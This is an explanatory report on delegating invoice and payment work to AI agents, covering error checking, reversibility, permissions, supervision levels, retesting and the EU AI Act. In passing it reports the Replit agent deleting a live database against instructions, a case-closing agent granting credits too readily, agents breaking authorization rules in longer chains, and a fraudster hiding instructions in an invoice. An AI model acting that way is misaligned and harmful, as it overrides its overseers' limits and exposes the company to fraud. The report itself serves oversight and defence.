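A better AI system can therefore make results worse. If the AI succeeded only 60 percent of the time, the worker facing 1.5 units of effort would still do the task by hand and succeed 75 percent of the time. At 65 percent, the worker delegates the task even though the AI is still less likely to succeed. Getting slightly better at checking can also make results worse, because a worker may start delegating before their checks are good enough to make up for the AI's errors.

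The workers in this model are perfectly rational, so the problem doesn't depend on automation bias. It could also arise with the invoices, where a review that catches 70 percent of errors saves the company $28 per invoice and takes $8 worth of the clerk's effort. A clerk who would personally lose less than about $229 from an undetected error is better off skipping the review.

In Huang and colleagues' model, the abrupt switches become gradual if delegating a larger share of the work gets steadily more burdensome for the worker, and rewarding visible checking makes more workers check. They don't test whether real workers behave this way, but they show how to estimate the model's parameters using one clinician's 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 cases entirely right alone and 15 with the AI, but spent about a third less time per case with the AI. The AI got 14 right by itself. The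 model implies that the clinician caught only 9 percent of the AI's errors, but the two-case difference between working alone and with the AI could easily be chance.

### Delegating to an agent with different aims

An agent's aims may also differ from the organization's. For example, an agent trained to close cases might grant suppliers credits too readily, because it can close a case once a satisfied supplier stops writing.

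*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when it's rational to delegate to such an agent, given how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its aims match those of the person delegating, and its reach (the options and problems it has access to).

They prove that a person must meet extremely strict conditions to be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent. Even if their aims are identical, the person must trust the agent's judgment completely: whenever the person learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, the person must expect that too. If their aims may differ, the person must also be prepared to agree with the agent's preferences after learning what it believes and wants. Hardly any manager could meet these conditions. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less, because the agent only has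 to do better than the person on average over the decisions likely to come up.

In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and earns an average of 2. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, but he is equally likely to overvalue every outcome by 4 or undervalue it by 3. If Alice let him decide, she would earn an average of 1.92, so his better information doesn't quite make up for his different aims.

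In another example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she never does. Bob can again rule out a value, but he cares less than Alice about the difference between large and small sums. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should hire him even at a fee of $50. That looks like a mistake, because Bob's choices earn her only about $23 on average before the fee. Their scoring method also counts in his favor the avoidance of losses that exist only because of his fee. At a fee of $10, though, Alice should hire Bob, which would still support their broader point that it can be worth hiring an agent whose aims differ from one's own.

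Reach, meaning what an agent can access, can matter more than either. If Alice and Bob think alike but Bob has access to two more boxes with good contents, he averages 1.90 per box and she averages 0.67. Reach can also be a reason not to delegate, because an agent with access to the bank account can make mistakes that a clerk who only matches invoices can't.

The theory assumes that both parties maximize expected value, which Herrmann and colleagues admit rarely holds in practice. It still gives the accounts department a good reason to delegate "match invoices under $1,000" before considering "run supplier payments". The department could learn by trial and error whether the agent's aims are close enough to its own for the small invoices, but Herrmann and colleagues point out that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

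### Rare catastrophes

Expected cost is a sensible guide when an organization makes the same kind of decision many times and can absorb the losses. It can lead to the wrong choice when a single loss could ruin the organization.

Suppose the checked agent saves the company $16 per invoice on 50,000 invoices a year, but has a one-in-a-million chance per invoice of triggering a fraudulent $5 million payment that the clerk would have stopped. That risk costs an average of $5 per invoice, so the agent would still save $11 on average. But over ten years there is a 39 percent chance of at least one such payment. A company that can't survive losing $5 million shouldn't accept that chance for $800,000 a year, even though the agent saves money on average.

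Testing won't settle the matter either. By the rule of three, showing that the chance of failure is below one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure, and the one-in-a-million figure used in the calculation was probably a guess.

By default, an organization should make a ruinous loss impossible rather than estimate its probability. For example, an agent can match invoices of any size, but a person keeps the steps that could cause such a loss, such as changing a supplier's bank details or releasing a payment larger than the company can afford to lose.

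### Irreversible actions

A review reduces losses only if somebody can still correct the error. If the agent has already sent the money, a reviewer who spots the mistake the next day may recover nothing. The expected cost is then $2 + $8 + $40 = $50, worse than not checking.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how far anyone can undo them. Complete restoration is possible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Correcting an entry in the accounts system can meet all three conditions, but a payment or an email to a supplier fails the last one.

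Restoring the earlier state can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased work someone else had added later. If a clerk has corrected twenty entries since the agent's mistake, restoring last night's backup could do more harm than the mistake did.

People may disagree about what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI suggestions. Of the 148 reviewed ratings, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes a reversibility ratio for a whole task, which a company could work out from the agent's tools before the task begins. The ratio could help with planning, but a task with nineteen harmless steps and one payment would look 95 percent reversible.

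By default, an agent should prepare an irreversible action and a person should carry it out. Waghmare and Sufi's software similarly requires approval before any action that nobody can fully undo. They applied such a rule to 1,209 recorded runs in which nothing was wrong and found that it would have interrupted a person about 1.6 times per run. That may be tolerable for payments, but if a department requires approval for everything, people are likely to approve actions without thinking about them.

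### Tasks unlike any tested

An organization can't compare costs for a task nobody has tested, because it has no error rate to use. With n = 0, the rule of three gives no upper limit on the error rate, and jaggedness makes it unsafe to borrow the rate from a similar-looking task.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests using an AI system only inside its validity envelope (the conditions under which people can predict that it will work) and rejecting other cases. This rule works only if the system's failures follow a pattern.

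The accounts department can roughly define the range its test invoices covered by listing their currencies, the largest amount, the number of deliveries per order, and which suppliers had several bank accounts. Ordinary software can then send any invoice outside that range to a clerk. The first invoice in Japanese yen would go to a clerk even if the agent reported 99 percent confidence. Some unfamiliar cases will still get through because nobody thought to list the feature that makes them different.

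So an untested task stays with people by default. Waghmare and Sufi's software similarly treats any action it doesn't recognize as irreversible until someone classifies it. A pilot alongside the clerk's work would require little more than $2 per invoice for the agent and the time to compare the answers. After 67 typical cases without an error, the department would have grounds to let the agent match such invoices itself.

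## Setting permissions, supervision and retesting

An agent that matches 67 typical invoices without an error may be good enough to work alone, but *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) warns that "capability is not authority". Before the agent works alone, someone has to decide which records it can open, which it can change, who will review its work and when the department should take the work back.

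### The delegation framework

Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as a series of decisions. Whoever delegates a job splits it into parts, finds a person or agent able to do each part, and considers how easily anyone could check or undo the result. They also decide how much authority to transfer, how to monitor the work and who answers for the outcome. Researchers have tested many of these elements, but separately:

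| Decision | In the accounts department | Relevant evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposition | Treat reading, matching and paying as separate tasks | Three experiments that divided tasks between people and AI in advance found a gain that could be chance |
| Matching | Compare the agent's profile with what the task demands | Demand ratings predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks moderately well |
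| Verifiability | Estimate how many wrong matches a clerk would catch | Even experts missed many planted errors |
| Reversibility | Find out how long a match stays correctable | Restoring a saved file also erased another person's later work |
| Monitoring | Choose which matches a clerk looks at | Agents' stated confidence often barely separates good work from bad |
| Authority | Let the agent clear invoices up to a limit | One permission system has proofs and speed tests, but no trial in a company |
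| Accountability | Name a manager who answers for the result | Making pilots accountable had no significant effect |

The framework as a whole is a proposal, which Tomašev and colleagues base largely on research about human organizations. The separate studies don't show how well the elements work together.

In management research, span of control is the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. For agents, it is the number one expert can oversee without getting too tired or missing too many errors. In the earlier example, a review cost $8 and an unaided match cost $30, so one clerk could review about as many matches as four clerks could make. But the department should measure what share of errors the clerk catches at that workload, since it may be lower than in a short test.

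### Levels of automation

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separate four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Each function can have its own level of automation. For example, an accounts agent might read every invoice on its own but have no permission to approve payment.

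For choosing and acting, they give a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores people. The middle levels are the most relevant to an accounts department:

| Level | What the computer does | Matching an invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent proposes a match and a clerk enters it |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | A clerk clicks to approve the match |
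| 6 | Acts unless a person objects in time | The match goes through at 5 p.m. unless a clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | The agent clears the invoice and adds it to a daily list |

When clerks are too busy to read every match, the unread ones wait at level 5, so some suppliers are paid late, but go through at level 6. The two levels may look nearly the same on a clerk's screen, but a department that switches to level 6 to clear a backlog loses its check on the days when clerks have the least time to object.

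Parasuraman and colleagues recommend judging a level of automation first by its effects on people, including their workload, complacency and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the severity of bad outcomes.

### Graduated trust

Medical training has a method for reducing supervision gradually. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed that supervisors decide how much supervision a trainee needs for each "entrustable professional activity", such as handing over patients at the end of a shift. The usual scale has five levels: the trainee observes, works with a supervisor in the room, works with a supervisor close by, works unsupervised, and finally supervises others. The same trainee may work unsupervised on one activity and need a supervisor in the room for another. Deciding task by task also suits AI agents, because an agent's success at one task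 is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

Supervisors also consider whether a trainee recognizes their own limits and asks for help. Agents tend to be overconfident, so the accounts department should test this directly. It could give the agent some invoices that match no order and see whether it stops.

The following plan takes one task, matching invoices under $1,000 that arrived in a single delivery, from trial to independent use.

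| Step | What the agent may do | What clerks do | Evidence needed for the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial | Read invoices, orders and delivery records | Match the same invoices without seeing the agent's answers | 67 typical matches without an error, and the agent stops when there is no matching order |
| Supervised | Propose matches in the accounts system | Approve or reject each match, and independently match a random one in 20 | At most seven agent errors in 1,000 independently matched invoices, and no attempt to exceed its permissions |
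| Independent | Clear matches within its limits | Independently match one in 20, and take the cases the agent passes on | Results stay in line with the earlier tests |

The second test is stricter because nobody will check most of the matches afterwards. Passing it gives 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1.4 percent, the rate below which skipping the review saves money. At 50,000 invoices a year, collecting the sample would take about five months.

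The agent in the earlier example got 1 percent of its easier invoices wrong, which is good enough, but it would pass this test only about 22 percent of the time. Keeping it supervised would add fairly little cost. Independent use with the one-in-20 check would cost about $11.10 per invoice, including losses from errors, compared with $12.40 for reviewing every match without the extra sample. A manager who distrusts these estimates could reasonably leave the agent at the second step.

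The department can also make the last step safer by paying suppliers on a fixed day. If the agent clears a bad match on Tuesday and the payment goes out on Friday, a clerk has three days to correct the mistake.

### Delegation contracts

Holmström proposes that managers record each arrangement in a delegation contract. The contract is an internal authorization for one agent in one workflow and has no legal force between the company and the vendor. An organization needs one when an AI system's output can become an official action without substantial human rework, but not when an employee uses a chatbot to edit a memo.

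Managers use the contract to set the boundaries of the task, the agent's permissions, the evidence it needs before acting, the conditions for escalation, its level of autonomy and the events that require a new approval. Holmström's main example is an agent that answers customers' billing questions, which is close to the accounts department's routine replies:

| Part of the contract | Example |
| --- | --- |
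| May do | Send a standard message about an invoice's status |
| May not do | Waive a fee or change payment terms |
| Evidence needed first | The invoice record, the account status, approved policy text and a successful ledger match |
| Must pass to a person | Contradictory records, signs of fraud, mentions of hardship or repeated complaints |
| Who can suspend it | The manager of the workflow or a risk reviewer |

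Holmström describes three levels of autonomy for an agent. At the first level the agent only advises, at the second it acts when specified checks pass, and at the third it completes a whole class of routine cases. The second and third levels are similar because in both the agent acts without a person approving each case. In the billing example, the second-level agent sends the status message, and the third-level agent also closes the case.

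An agent's authority can grow without anyone deciding that it should. If the agent drafts replies in the same window where clerks press "send", and a manager then sets a target for replies per hour, clerks may soon be sending drafts unread. Holmström therefore treats reading records, drafting, sending messages and changing records as decisions that each need their own approval.

Holmström illustrates the contract but doesn't test whether companies that use one have fewer failures. The organization has to supply the performance thresholds in the template. A threshold of 99 percent is a guess unless a test supports it, even if several managers have signed it.

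### Limited permissions

A contract can forbid an action without preventing it. The Replit agent, for example, deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that instructions to the model can't reliably protect a system once the agent has powerful tools. They recommend least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs and having separate software refuse everything else.

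Limiting an agent's permissions helps protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. A fraudster could put invisible text in an invoice telling the agent to replace a supplier's bank details. If the agent has no access to bank details, the attack fails even if the agent tries to follow the instruction.

Ibrahim and Li want every agent to have its own identity instead of using an employee's login. Software would check each action against the authority the agent has at that moment. That authority might expire after an hour or apply only inside the office network. They think OAuth, a common standard for letting one application act on a user's behalf, is a poor fit because its permissions stay fixed once issued. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's but restricting its access like that of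 "an untrusted service account".

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total loss. An agent that can clear invoices of up to $1,000 and processes 200 a day could wrongly clear $200,000 in a day before anyone checks, so the department also needs a daily limit.

Ibrahim and Li prove that their method preserves a company's existing access rules, and measure how much it slows permission checks on large artificial examples. Neither result establishes whether those rules are sensible.

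### Agents that delegate to other agents

An invoice agent may pass parts of its work to other agents, for instance by asking one to read a scan and another to write to the supplier. Ibrahim and Li require authority to narrow at each step. If P₁ is the set of actions the department allows the first agent, and P₂ and P₃ are the sets allowed to the next two in the chain, then

P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The agent that reads the scan might get access to a single invoice and no power to change anything. It could still pass a fraudster's hidden instruction back to the first agent as part of the text, so the first agent needs narrow permissions too.

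Agents can also misunderstand one another while staying within their permissions. In a long chain, each agent may accept a slightly distorted request and pass it on. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is too ambiguous and to question it or ask a person.

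Some evidence suggests that longer chains of agents are riskier. Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and colleagues in which agents in some centralized hierarchies broke authorization rules more often as the chain grew longer, even though they completed more of the work. A manager who tracked only completed invoices would have seen an improvement. Pan and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that a chain of agents with no new information can do worse than one ideal decision-maker with the same information. An additional agent is easier to justify if it can consult a record the others can't see.

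In medical training, supervising others is the last level of trust that a trainee reaches. A department could apply the same order to AI agents, letting an agent delegate to other agents only after the department has tested them all working together.

### When to retest

Test results apply to the system that was tested. Pan and colleagues advise recording every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever the change might affect. Holmström also advises retesting after incidents and when people start overriding the agent more or less often.

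| Trigger | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | The vendor replaces the underlying model | Return to supervised use, and rerun the stored test invoices along with some recent ones |
| Changed scaffold | The accounts system gets a new delivery field | Rerun every task that uses the field |
| Changed task mix | Suppliers start splitting more orders | Recalculate the error rate, and test any new kind of case |
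| Changed error pattern | Clerks reject many matches from one supplier | Send that supplier's invoices to clerks until someone finds the cause |

A change in the mix of tasks can do harm even when the agent stays the same. The agent in the earlier example got 1 percent of ordinary invoices and 41 percent of part deliveries wrong. If part deliveries rose from 10 to 20 percent of the work, its average error rate would go from 5 to 9 percent. If clerks already handled the part deliveries instead, they would have twice as many to process.

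The department can use the invoices that clerks match independently to spot a change in the agent's error pattern. Checking one in 20 of about 1,000 invoices a week gives a weekly sample of 50. With a true error rate of 1 percent, three or more errors would appear in the sample by chance in about one week in 70, so three is a sensible threshold for investigating. If the error rate jumped to 5 percent, the sample would reach this threshold with a probability of 46 percent in any one week and 91 percent within four weeks. Over those four weeks, the agent would make about 200 errors instead of 40.

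The weekly sample is therefore too slow to be the only protection against a bad model update. The department should ask its vendor for notice of updates, or for the right to stay on a fixed version. It could also run a few dozen known invoices every night, which would reveal a large drop in performance but probably miss a small one.

A fall in overrides is harder to interpret than a rise, because the agent may have improved or the clerks may have stopped reading its matches. Planting errors among the matches can help show which happened.

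### The EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties on supervision apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* page summarizes the duties of deployers, the organizations that use such a system in their work. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. If they use it in the workplace, they must also inform the affected workers and their representatives.

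The consolidated legal text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence". *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that these people must also have the training, authority and support they need.

Article 14 covers the system's design, which has to allow human oversight during use, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page states. As adopted in 2024, the article lists five things that the overseer must be able to do:

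- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the high-risk duties of providers and deployers now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems covered by Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into products covered by Annex I. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms the 2027 date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The AI literacy duty already applies, so organizations that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of them.

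An agent that matches invoices is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists employment screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure as examples from Annex III. But as adopted, the annex also covers systems that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behavior or evaluate their performance. An AI system that assigned disputes to clerks in the accounts department based on their individual records could therefore be high-risk.

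Meeting these duties wouldn't guarantee effective supervision. The overseer must be able to stay aware of automation bias, but in the flight experiments, training about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

### Liability for a chatbot's mistake

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about bereavement fare refunds, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada pointed out that another page of its website had the correct rules, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages. DPEX Network's *The Governance Paradox of Agentic AI* also recounts the case.

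If a court asked whether a company had taken reasonable care with an agent, records of the agent's tests, permissions and reviews would be useful evidence.

### What companies do

Anthropic's interviews with 58 companies, published in November 2026, give some idea of how companies supervise AI. All 58 are customers of Anthropic, which sells Claude. Faisal notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) that the researchers chose companies for their range and didn't try to make the sample representative. The interviews can therefore show what kinds of arrangement exist, but not how common they are.

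A Chinese account of the interviews, Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), describes a law firm where AI writes the first drafts of some documents. Junior lawyers revise the drafts with senior lawyers so that the juniors still learn to judge such work.

Another company introduced an AI tool for approving documents and hoped to double its reviewers' output. Some reviewers now finish in two minutes, while others still take more than ten. Managers considered rewarding speed with gift cards. That would be risky unless they knew how many errors each group catches, because a two-minute reviewer may be efficient or may have stopped checking.

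Supervision takes a lot of time at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues report that employees now build tools to see what their agents are doing and spend time monitoring the agents. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Approvals are therefore slow, but the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes they prevent. In an earlier Anthropic survey, most staff felt able to "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work.

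Managers may also not know what their staff have delegated. Huxiu describes a legal assistant who refused to share a successful way of working with AI, and employees who hid how much time it saved them. They had some reason for secrecy, because among the uses where interviewees described a benefit, 55 percent increased the company's output and only 7 percent benefited employees directly. A company that wants an accurate list of the tasks its agents do may have to let employees keep some of the time they save.
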